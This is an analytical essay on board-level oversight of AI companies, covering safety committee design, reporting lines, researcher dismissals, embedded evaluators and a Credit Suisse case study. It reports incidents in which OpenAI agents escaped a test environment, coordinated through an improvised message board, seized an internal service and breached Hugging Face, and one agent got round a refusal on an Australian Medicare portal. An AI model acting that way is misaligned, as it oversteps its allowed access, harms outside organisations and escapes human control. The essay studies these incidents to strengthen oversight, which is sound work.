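Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest committee member, is unusually strong on context, and his case shows how hard it can be to place a real person on the two scales. He joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer there. His appointment should also help OpenAI keep its promise to the attorneys general to have another foundation director who is not a director of the company.

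Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he worked on testing frontier models. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as TheWrap reported in 2023.

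Few people could match his technical knowledge. His knowledge of OpenAI is less current, because he left before ChatGPT existed and the company has since grown much larger. He will have to relearn how its teams work and who has influence.

His independence is harder to judge. His five years away from OpenAI exceed the three that stock exchange rules require, and his public views suggest that he does not need the company's approval. But he may still have friends among its researchers. Neither the announcement nor his own statement mentions whether he kept any financial interest in OpenAI from his time as an employee, an obvious question for the other committee members to ask. Having been a trustee at Anthropic, he can compare the two companies, but executives might wonder whether he would favour a rival's approach.

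In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, presented this as criticism of the firm, but Christiano wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's own safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously its leaders took the problem.

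Christiano's statement also shows how background knowledge can strengthen a challenge. He argues that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to evade human control and hide the evidence. A lawyer on the committee could repeat that worry, but someone who helped develop this kind of training can ask which rewards OpenAI used, what behaviour they might encourage and how staff checked for it. Christiano can also question the company's forecasts. OpenAI has predicted that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months, while he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

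The recusals in the announcement apply to his government work as an adviser at CAISI, where he will withdraw from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. This stops him from judging OpenAI for the government while helping to oversee it, and from testing its rivals' products. The government also loses an experienced evaluator's help with that work. The announcement lists no recusals from committee business, so the committee would still need a rule on whether he could take part in its reply if CAISI raised a concern about an OpenAI model.

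Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, his record as a critic is weak evidence of what he will achieve on the committee. A change that OpenAI published and explained after one of his objections would be much stronger evidence.

### Mixed membership

The most direct way to combine context and independence is to seat people who have different amounts of each. Using the invented figures, suppose an insider and an outsider both sit on the committee, and what one notices is unrelated to what the other notices. If each acts alone, the chance that at least one of them stops the flaw is about 45%. If the insider tells the outsider everything she sees and only the outsider challenges management, the chance rises to about 77%. If she passes on only half of what she sees, it is about 52%.

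Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether insiders speak freely to their colleagues, and an employee has little reason to do so when their boss is in the room. This was a weakness of OpenAI's first committee, where employees sat with their chief executive.

It is safer to give the votes to outsiders and insiders who left long ago, and to invite current staff to speak without voting. The committee can question those staff without their managers present. It should also avoid relying on the same two or three people, because the chief executive and anyone who wants to influence them may learn who they are.

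### A technical staff for the committee

A small technical staff can give independent directors more context without giving an insider a vote. Three or four people might be enough if they focus on the few decisions that need the committee's consent. Before a release, they could read the raw test results, check whether the company tested the version it plans to ship, and tell the directors which claims look weak.

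Suppose management reports that a model refused 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The committee's staff might read a sample of the requests and find that most were crude, with few of the indirect questions a trained biologist would ask. The staff would not need to design a better test themselves, because the directors could ask management for one and withhold consent until they saw the results.

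The committee should hire these people, set their pay and be the only body that can dismiss them. As with members, fixed cash pay is better than shares. Their next job is a harder problem, because the company they have been checking is among the employers most likely to want them. A ban on working there for a year or two would help, but good candidates may refuse it unless the committee pays them for some of that time.

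The staff need to be able to read internal documents and test logs at any time, and to talk to engineers without asking a manager first. They rarely need a copy of the model's weights, and the committee should avoid giving them one because each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

Staff on loan from the company, like those OpenAI has to lend its foundation, are a cheaper option. Engineers on loan can explain how a system works better than almost anyone else, but they return to their old managers afterwards, so they are more useful for answering the committee's questions than for deciding what to ask.

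Even giving the committee its own staff has drawbacks. The staff may come to see the company's engineers as colleagues, or executives may become as guarded with them as with a strict board. Directors may start approving whatever the staff recommend. The chair can test for this by asking each member to explain the main risk of a release in her own words before the staff present their view.

### Rotation and observers

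Replacing members after a fixed term limits how close they become to the company, but the committee loses each departing member's knowledge of it. Suppose a new member has a 0.3 chance of seeing a flaw and a 0.9 chance of pressing management on it. Each year, the chance of seeing it rises by 0.1 and the chance of pressing management falls by 0.1.

| Time on the committee | Seeing | Pressing | Stopping |
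|---|---|---|---|
| On joining | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| After three years | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| After six years | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

On these figures, a member is most useful in the middle of a six-year term. Real members will change at different speeds, and some will never become reluctant to object. But the pattern is a reason to stagger terms so that one or two members leave at a time. The longest-serving member can then tell the newest what to look for, and the newest can press executives on it. If all the members leave together, executives will know far more than anyone on the new committee.

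The committee can also rotate its staff between subjects, for example by moving someone from weapons testing to computer security after two years. Staff who move will lose some expertise, but they will be less attached to any one team and may notice faults that their predecessors had got used to.

Observers, such as Kolter and Christiano on OpenAI's company board, learn about the company without becoming its directors. They can find out that management has promised customers a new model by a certain month, and ask about its safety tests before the company has spent a year preparing the launch.

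Adams and Ferreira's theory suggests that the chief executive may tell the whole board less if an observer from the risk committee is in the room when he asks for advice. He could also move the frank discussion to private calls before the meeting. The observer can look for signs of this by comparing the board's papers with what safety staff tell the committee, and by asking for any briefing that other directors received without her.

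## Getting information that management does not control

Executives write or approve most of what directors read about a company, and bad news can be left out before it reaches the board even if nobody lies. An engineer might report that she ran out of time to test whether a model helps people make one class of toxin. Her team leader tells the head of safety that testing is "substantially complete", and the directors get a slide with a green circle next to biological risk. Nobody on the committee has a reason to ask about toxins. Directors can guard against this by arranging several ways to hear from people below the chief executive, and Delaware law requires them to make at least some effort.

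### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to have a system that brings them the information they need to oversee the business, including whether it obeys the law. The state's Court of Chancery set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any system, or by having one and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

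Shareholders rarely got far with such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received a series of bad hygiene reports, but the board did not regularly discuss food safety or require managers to raise it. The directors answered that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court found this inadequate. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board needed its own way to oversee it. The directors of an AI developer could offer a similar defence by citing its safety framework and testing teams, but these show only that management has a system for safety, not that the board oversees it.

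The 2021 Boeing decision is the closest precedent for a company whose engineering can kill people. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and shareholders sued the directors. The judge let the main claim go ahead because, on the facts the shareholders alleged, the board had not set up most of what a reporting system needs.

| What Boeing's board lacked | An equivalent at an AI company |
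|---|---|
| A committee responsible for aircraft safety | A risk committee whose charter covers dangerous models |
| Regular time for safety at board meetings | Time at every meeting for incidents and test results |
| A rule that management must report on safety | A fixed list of results and incidents that staff must send |
| A way for employees' safety complaints to reach directors | A reporting line that ends with an independent director |

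Boeing's executives talked to the board about safety, but they chose when to do so and in what terms. The shareholders in both cases first used a legal right to inspect company records, then relied heavily on what the minutes left out. A committee that discusses a safety problem therefore has good reason to record what it asked and what management answered.

These claims remain very hard to win. The judge who decided *Caremark* called them "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must show bad faith, which means much more than carelessness, and even the Blue Bell and Boeing cases settled before trial, for $60 million and $237.5 million. In 2022 the same court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers had used its product to break into its customers' systems. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more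 than two years, but it had assigned the subject to a committee, and the judge saw poor oversight rather than bad faith. He also noted that the company had not broken any law.

That last point limits the duty at AI companies, because few laws yet set safety standards for models. The duty also protects the company, so any damages go to the company rather than to people a dangerous model has injured. A board that does just enough to avoid being sued could still know very little.

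### A chief risk officer who reports to the committee

In a bank, the chief risk officer usually runs the second line, the teams that oversee how others manage risk. Regulation YY requires this officer at large US banks to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. An AI company could copy this arrangement so that its committee hears from someone who can compare risks across teams. That officer might point out, for example, that the research group plans to train a much more capable model while the security group still can't protect the current one from theft.

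A chief executive can weaken this channel without closing it by editing the officer's papers, leaving her out of early planning or hinting that criticism could reduce her bonus. The committee should therefore approve her appointment, pay and dismissal, and she should send it her papers without clearing them with management first. Executives who disagree can attach comments.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether a model should go ahead. He is well informed, but when he reports on those decisions to the board, he is partly assessing his own work.

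Public accounts conflict over who assesses catastrophic risks at OpenAI. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had moved the head of its preparedness team to other work. The team was responsible for tracking and forecasting catastrophic risks from the company's models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives both versions, including a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

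In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams take responsibility for particular risks, so the dispute is largely about whether these people still form a team. The arrangement may work well, since a specialist who sits with the engineers can learn of a problem sooner. But Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks. That would matter if a model was fairly good at both hacking and improving other models, and each specialist judged one of those abilities tolerable but nobody considered the two together.

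The Safety and Security Committee has to know who combines the separate assessments, whether that person can change them, and whether any specialist disagreed with the result. Jain may combine them, but that would make her the main source for directors who are supposed to check management's view. A charter could require management to consult the committee before reorganising the people who write the committee's assessments.

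### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should have internal auditors, as large companies in other industries commonly do. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board or one of its committees. He argued that they could find risk controls that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

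Auditors can also check the committee's other sources of information, which hardly anyone else can do. They might take fifty alerts from the system that monitors AI agents and check who investigated each one, how serious that person thought it was and whether it appeared in the committee's papers. If six serious alerts went no further than one manager, the directors would learn about both the alerts and the manager.

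Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. The last problem is severe at an AI company. An auditor trained in accounting can confirm that a safety test took place, but she may not notice that the test was too easy. The company could pair her with an engineer from a team that had no part in the test.

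Management can also undermine auditors by controlling their annual plan, keeping them away from secret projects, or marking their findings as resolved before anyone has fixed them. The committee should approve the audit plan and let only the auditors close findings. Audits will still come too late for many releases because they usually examine finished work.

### Sessions without executives

The New York Stock Exchange requires non-management directors to meet regularly without executives, and audit committees to meet separately with the internal auditors from time to time. A risk committee can likewise meet privately with the chief risk officer, the head of security and a few engineers. Staff who would not contradict their boss at a meeting may admit in private that they wanted another month of testing. A director can help by asking what was cut from an earlier draft of the committee's paper.

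If private sessions with staff are held only on request, executives can infer from a request that something is wrong, and staff may be afraid to make one. Holding a private session at the end of every meeting avoids this. Executives can still influence what the committee hears by choosing who attends or questioning them afterwards, so the committee should choose some of the staff itself, including people well below senior management. The minutes should record what action the directors want without identifying who prompted it.

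### How an employee's report reaches Anthropic's board

Private sessions reach only the people whom directors think to invite. A reporting line lets any employee start the conversation. Anthropic describes three such channels on its Transparency Hub: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its models, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has examined the policy behind the anonymous channel. A report travels as follows:

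1. The employee writes to a website run by NAVEX, an outside company, and can do so anonymously. Research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it too.
2. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. When AIWI reviewed the policy, this was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders.
3. If the report is about the officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, instead.
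4. The officer updates the board. The October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required regular updates on substantial cases of non-compliance and on overall trends.

The officer can delay an ordinary report by investigating it slowly, or stop it by deciding that it is not substantial enough for the board. This is awkward because he also helps decide whether the company has met the policy. Amodei can delay or stop a report about him. She is a director, so such a report formally reaches the board, but she is also an executive and the chief executive's sister. An employee who believes that Anthropic's leaders as a group are breaking the policy cannot use this process to reach an independent director.

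Sending each report automatically to an independent member of the safety and risk committee would fix most of this. The officer could still investigate but could no longer decide whether the board heard about a report. The channel would still be narrow. AIWI stresses that it covers only breaches of this one policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. A company might release several models in a quarter, so a committee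 should ask to see urgent reports within days.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A reporting line is of little use if employees think that using it will cost them their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed their objections to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and described what had happened to each of them:

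- Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
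- Mikita Balesni had worked with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. He denies sharing intellectual property, and the letter says he discussed the work with board members and senior executives as he went.
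- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to, and that she reported the matter within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They did not publish the evidence, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

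The two sides were close on policy. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it supported all three. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports Wang's remark that OpenAI's leaders were saying they strongly agreed with the letter.

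Nobody outside the company can tell whose account of the dismissals is right. The employees have an interest in their version, and a company may have proper reasons to say little about its staff. But OpenAI could have given the three employees written reasons without publishing anything. The letter also mentions a rumoured allegation about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody put to them.

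The committee is well placed to investigate the three dismissals, since it can ask for the investigation file and have its own lawyers interview both sides. OpenAI's published reply came from research leaders, who are part of the management criticized in the letter. The remaining staff would have trusted a finding from the committee more, even if it upheld all three dismissals.

The case also shows how one decision can damage two channels of information. Korbak was both an employee who raised concerns and the person through whom METR got technical information, so other staff who deal with evaluators now have to wonder what they may say. SB 53 gives them limited help because it protects certain reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, but does not list outside evaluators. The letter suggests a written rule on how employees may work with outside safety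 organisations, which would take OpenAI very little effort. A committee could also require management to notify it before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

### Embedding outside evaluators

Outside evaluators do not depend on the chief executive for a promotion or a reference, so they can write things that an employee might not. But the company must give them access. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow with "employee-like access".

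On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-level access and would publish its results. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ widely, as shown in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

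| Evaluator | What it gets | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI approves in advance the employees it can talk to | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs formal confirmation or its own proof before it publishes what employees say |
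| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, studying how good OpenAI's alignment tests are | A handful of models, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on models it uses only internally |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee could not warn the team about her manager without the company finding out.

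OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to more staff. It also gives them some of the material its own researchers use, such as source code and partly trained models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most outside testers have had less access. But the four projects mostly study models, and Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents, so directors would clearly benefit from an outsider who can check the company's controls.

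The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Evaluators would be under less pressure to please management if a committee selected them and set their scope.

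Even independent evaluators with good access can miss things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Directors should ask how much of the evidence a person read.

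An evaluator's report can also rest on evidence that the public never sees. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relies on such evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Anthropic shares its risk reports with the board and the trust, so its directors could ask to see the evidence and judge for themselves.

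Transluce's agreement with OpenAI offers the best example for a committee to follow. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including any on internal models that Transluce cannot publish. Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to executives and the committee, and can also raise concerns with the committee directly. But OpenAI receives the report before publication, and persistent executives might persuade an evaluator to soften a finding at that stage. The committee could guard against this by asking for each draft on the day management receives it and comparing it with the final version.

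## Diagnosing a company process

Auditors, staff and outside evaluators can tell a committee that something looks wrong, but the directors have to find out why. The directors can't study the whole company, but one director can study a single process in perhaps three or four days spread over a month, with an assistant to collect the documents.

### Six steps for a part-time director

1. Choose one process whose failure could do serious harm, and keep it narrow. "Security" is too broad. "What staff do after an alert shows that an AI agent has left its test environment" is about right.
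2. Read the written rule. For each step, note who acts, what prompts them, how long they have and who can overrule them. Any blank is already a finding.
3. Trace two or three real cases from beginning to end, using the original alerts, messages and minutes. The director should pick them from a complete list, because management will tend to offer the cases it is proud of.
4. Interview the people at each step separately, starting with the most junior. Ask what they knew, when they knew it, whom they told and what they expected that person to do.
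5. Compare the rule with what happened. Look for steps that nobody owned and warnings that someone received but nobody acted on.
6. Propose a remedy with a named owner and a date, and say what evidence would show that it works.

Separate interviews matter because two people may each have thought the other was handling a problem. If the director interviews them together, they will probably settle on one version before she notices that their accounts differ.

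At least one of the cases should be an alert that turned out to be harmless. After a disaster, the alert that mattered looks obvious, but staff may have handled dozens like it that month. If they had no way to tell it from the harmless ones, the company needs better alerts, but if they could have and didn't, the fault is in how they decide.

A single case is enough to show that a step in a process has no owner. Three cases are too few to show how often the process fails, so that is a question for internal auditors with a larger sample.

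### How Credit Suisse's warnings stopped

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos, could not pay what it owed. Archegos invested the fortune of a former hedge fund manager, Bill Hwang. The bank's board appointed four directors to investigate, and their law firm conducted more than 80 interviews. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes their findings in enough detail to follow the six steps.

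Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos when the shares rose and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank held a deposit to protect itself. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard deposit from an average of 20% of a position's value to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars as the position grew. If a $100 million position doubled in value, the $7.5 million deposit would cover only 3.75% of it.

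The bank had limits on how much it could lose if Archegos failed to pay. A second-line credit risk team set these limits, and a first-line risk team inside the business had to keep Archegos within them. Both teams saw the danger growing.

| Warning | Who had it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2020 the estimated possible loss was more than 25 times its $20 million limit | Both risk teams | The bank had changed how it calculated the figure, and staff no longer trusted it |
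| In July 2020 the loss in a simulated market crash was more than three times its $250 million limit | Both risk teams | The business asked for a milder simulation, and the credit risk team agreed |
| The first-line team had too few experienced people, and its new head had been a salesman who served Archegos | A credit analyst and his supervisor | The first-line team told them it was making progress |
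| In February 2021 the bank's stricter deposit rules would have required another $3 billion | The head of the first-line team | The investigators found no evidence that he told the credit risk team |
| Archegos held similar positions through other banks, so all of them might sell at once | Analysts in both teams | Nobody raised it when senior executives met in March |
| In March 2021 Archegos's swap positions came to about $20 billion, against $5 billion for the next largest client | A committee of senior executives | They told neither the head of the investment bank nor the board |

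The executives' committee first discussed Archegos in September 2020. It set no deadline for bringing the client back within its limits and did not discuss Archegos again for nearly six months. In March it decided to ask for $250 million more if Archegos kept ignoring a proposal for larger deposits. The bank never collected this money, which was less than a fifth of what the proposal would have required, and nobody who attended the meeting could later remember where the figure came from.

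Under the committee's terms of reference, members escalated a case to the head of the investment bank only if they could not agree. They agreed on Archegos, so they did not escalate it. A rule based on the size or duration of a breach would have required them to do so months earlier.

Archegos appeared in the board's papers once, in December 2020, on page 47 of an appendix, among many other clients. The minutes record no discussion of it. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of the problem on 24 March, the day before Archegos failed to pay.

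A director who only read the rules would have found little wrong. The investigators concluded that the bank's controls were adequate on paper and that its systems had identified the risk. She would have learned much more by tracing one case. If she had asked in the autumn of 2020 for every client that had been over a limit for three months, Archegos would have been on the list, and the credit analyst could have explained why. Interviews would also have shown her that nobody took responsibility for American swaps, since each of the two heads of the business that dealt with Archegos said they were not his responsibility.

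The board had ordered an inquiry a year earlier, after the bank lost $214 million on another client, Malachite. The inquiry led the bank to set up the executives' committee that later failed to stop its dealings with Archegos. The bank also looked for other clients like Malachite, but only in the unit that had lost the money, which reported none. Archegos belonged to a different unit. A director who is offered a remedy should ask where else the same fault could occur, and have someone outside the business units check.

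The investigation's obvious weakness is that the bank paid for it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* notes that it largely supported the bank's first response. Directors also had a clear interest in a finding that the warnings never reached them. But regulators in Britain and the United States reached similarly harsh conclusions about the management of the business.

### The Hugging Face breach

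OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a similar pattern, but over weeks rather than years. OpenAI published a technical report on it that August. The agents were taking hacking tests in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI attributes most of what happened to a model it used only for internal research.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
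|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders linked unusual activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and told the supplier |
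| 7 July | The service was running again | Hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to the hacking tests | Responders began stopping them within six hours |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

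The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had its first sighting 46 days before the break-in began, an alert 14 days before, and proof of a serious compromise six days before. OpenAI took nine days after the break-in began to recognise that its own agents were involved.

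The most useful detail for a director is a gap between two groups of staff. The responders of 27 June knew that agents were leaving each other messages. More than a week later, as OpenAI was repairing the damage, neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents. The knowledge was already inside the company, but the people who might have kept the tests closed did not have it. A director would want to ask:

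- Whom did the team that saw the activity in May tell, and what did it expect them to do?
- Did the on-call staff on 27 June need anyone's permission to let the test continue? What would have made them stop it?
- Who wrote up the June alert, and who read it before 7 July?
- Who approved the restart, and what did that person think had caused the compromise?
- Had staff seen similar alerts that turned out to be harmless?

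OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but says it is judging with hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The last question in the list would help settle how far hindsight is a fair excuse. Hindsight is a better excuse for the June alert than for the restart, because by 7 July responders had already found that agents had taken over part of the company's systems.

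OpenAI's report does not say when the Safety and Security Committee learned of any of this. It describes regular updates to "executive leadership" during the response, and mentions the committee only to explain its general role. Its members may have heard on 20 July, well before then, or only when the public did. They know when they learned, and that date should be the first entry in their own timeline.

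### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into restricted parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The site had refused it some information, and it got round the refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates this to 18 June. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because it began a wide review of its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI deserves some credit for the breadth of that review, since Credit Suisse's search after Malachite covered only one unit.

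Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to Australia's parliament.

| Step | Delay | What a committee should ask |
|---|---|---|
| From the access on 18 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, which existed by 12 August | Up to 55 days | Why did no alert reach staff at the time, and which other agents was nobody watching? |
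| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September | At least 29 days | Which facts were still missing, and who decided to wait for them? |
| From the email to the agency's staff reading it on 11 September | Almost 36 hours | Who chose the address, and did anyone telephone? |
| From then to the prime minister's office on 19 September | 8 days | Did OpenAI check that its warning had reached someone who could act on it? |

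The first two delays add up to 84 days, or 83 by Australian dates, because it was already early on 19 June there. OpenAI may have found the incident before 12 August, in which case the first delay was shorter and the second longer.

OpenAI explained the second delay as time spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some of this delay was reasonable, because the company was reviewing billions of agent runs and a false report would have wasted a foreign government's time. But the agency's staff confirmed the weakness four days after they read the email, with a weekend in between, and took the site offline the same day. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

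OpenAI also sent the warning to a mailbox where members of the public report security problems, although it had a team in Australia that could have called someone. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained about the delay and promised to find out why the government's systems had not detected the access either. The government therefore had faults too, but OpenAI's committee can only fix the company's.

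A director can learn more from comparing the two incidents than from either alone. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. The difference may be innocent, since Hugging Face was already investigating and OpenAI needed its help to confirm the link. Still, it suggests that how quickly OpenAI gave a warning depended more on circumstances than on a rule.

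One possible cause is the way staff rate incidents. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and both the agency and Australia's deputy prime minister regarded the effect as minor. Staff who rank incidents by the data lost would rate this one low, but a committee concerned with loss of control would rate it much higher because the agent ignored a refusal on a live government website. The director could test this by asking who rated the incident in August and what rating they gave it.

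By mid-September OpenAI had a timetable for telling the public about such incidents. According to an Australian official's email, which cited news reports, it allowed six business days for an incident that was ready to disclose and twelve for one that needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. But the official didn't say when the period begins or how soon OpenAI must warn the affected organisation. A director reading the full rule should look for both.

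The published accounts do not show when the Safety and Security Committee heard about the Medicare incident either. If it heard in August, its members should ask why they accepted the wait. If it heard in September, they should ask why the security team could keep a record of a breached government website for a month without telling them.

### OpenAI's remedies against the diagnosis

Much of the long action plan in OpenAI's August report covers stronger barriers around test environments, changes to training, and closer monitoring of what agents do and how they reason. These measures are necessary, and few directors could improve on them. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had an alert two weeks before it, and the staff who investigated let the test go on, so better alerts will help only if people respond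 to them differently.

The plan does address that. OpenAI now calls staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff seem to have needed a reason to stop the test. This is probably the best remedy in the plan. A director can check whether staff follow it by asking how many of these alerts remained unresolved after 30 minutes, and how many of those led to a pause.

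OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests across the company. Its *Safety* news page lists one called Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026 as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Such a tool would save time once someone has decided to use it, but on 27 June the difficulty was in making that decision.

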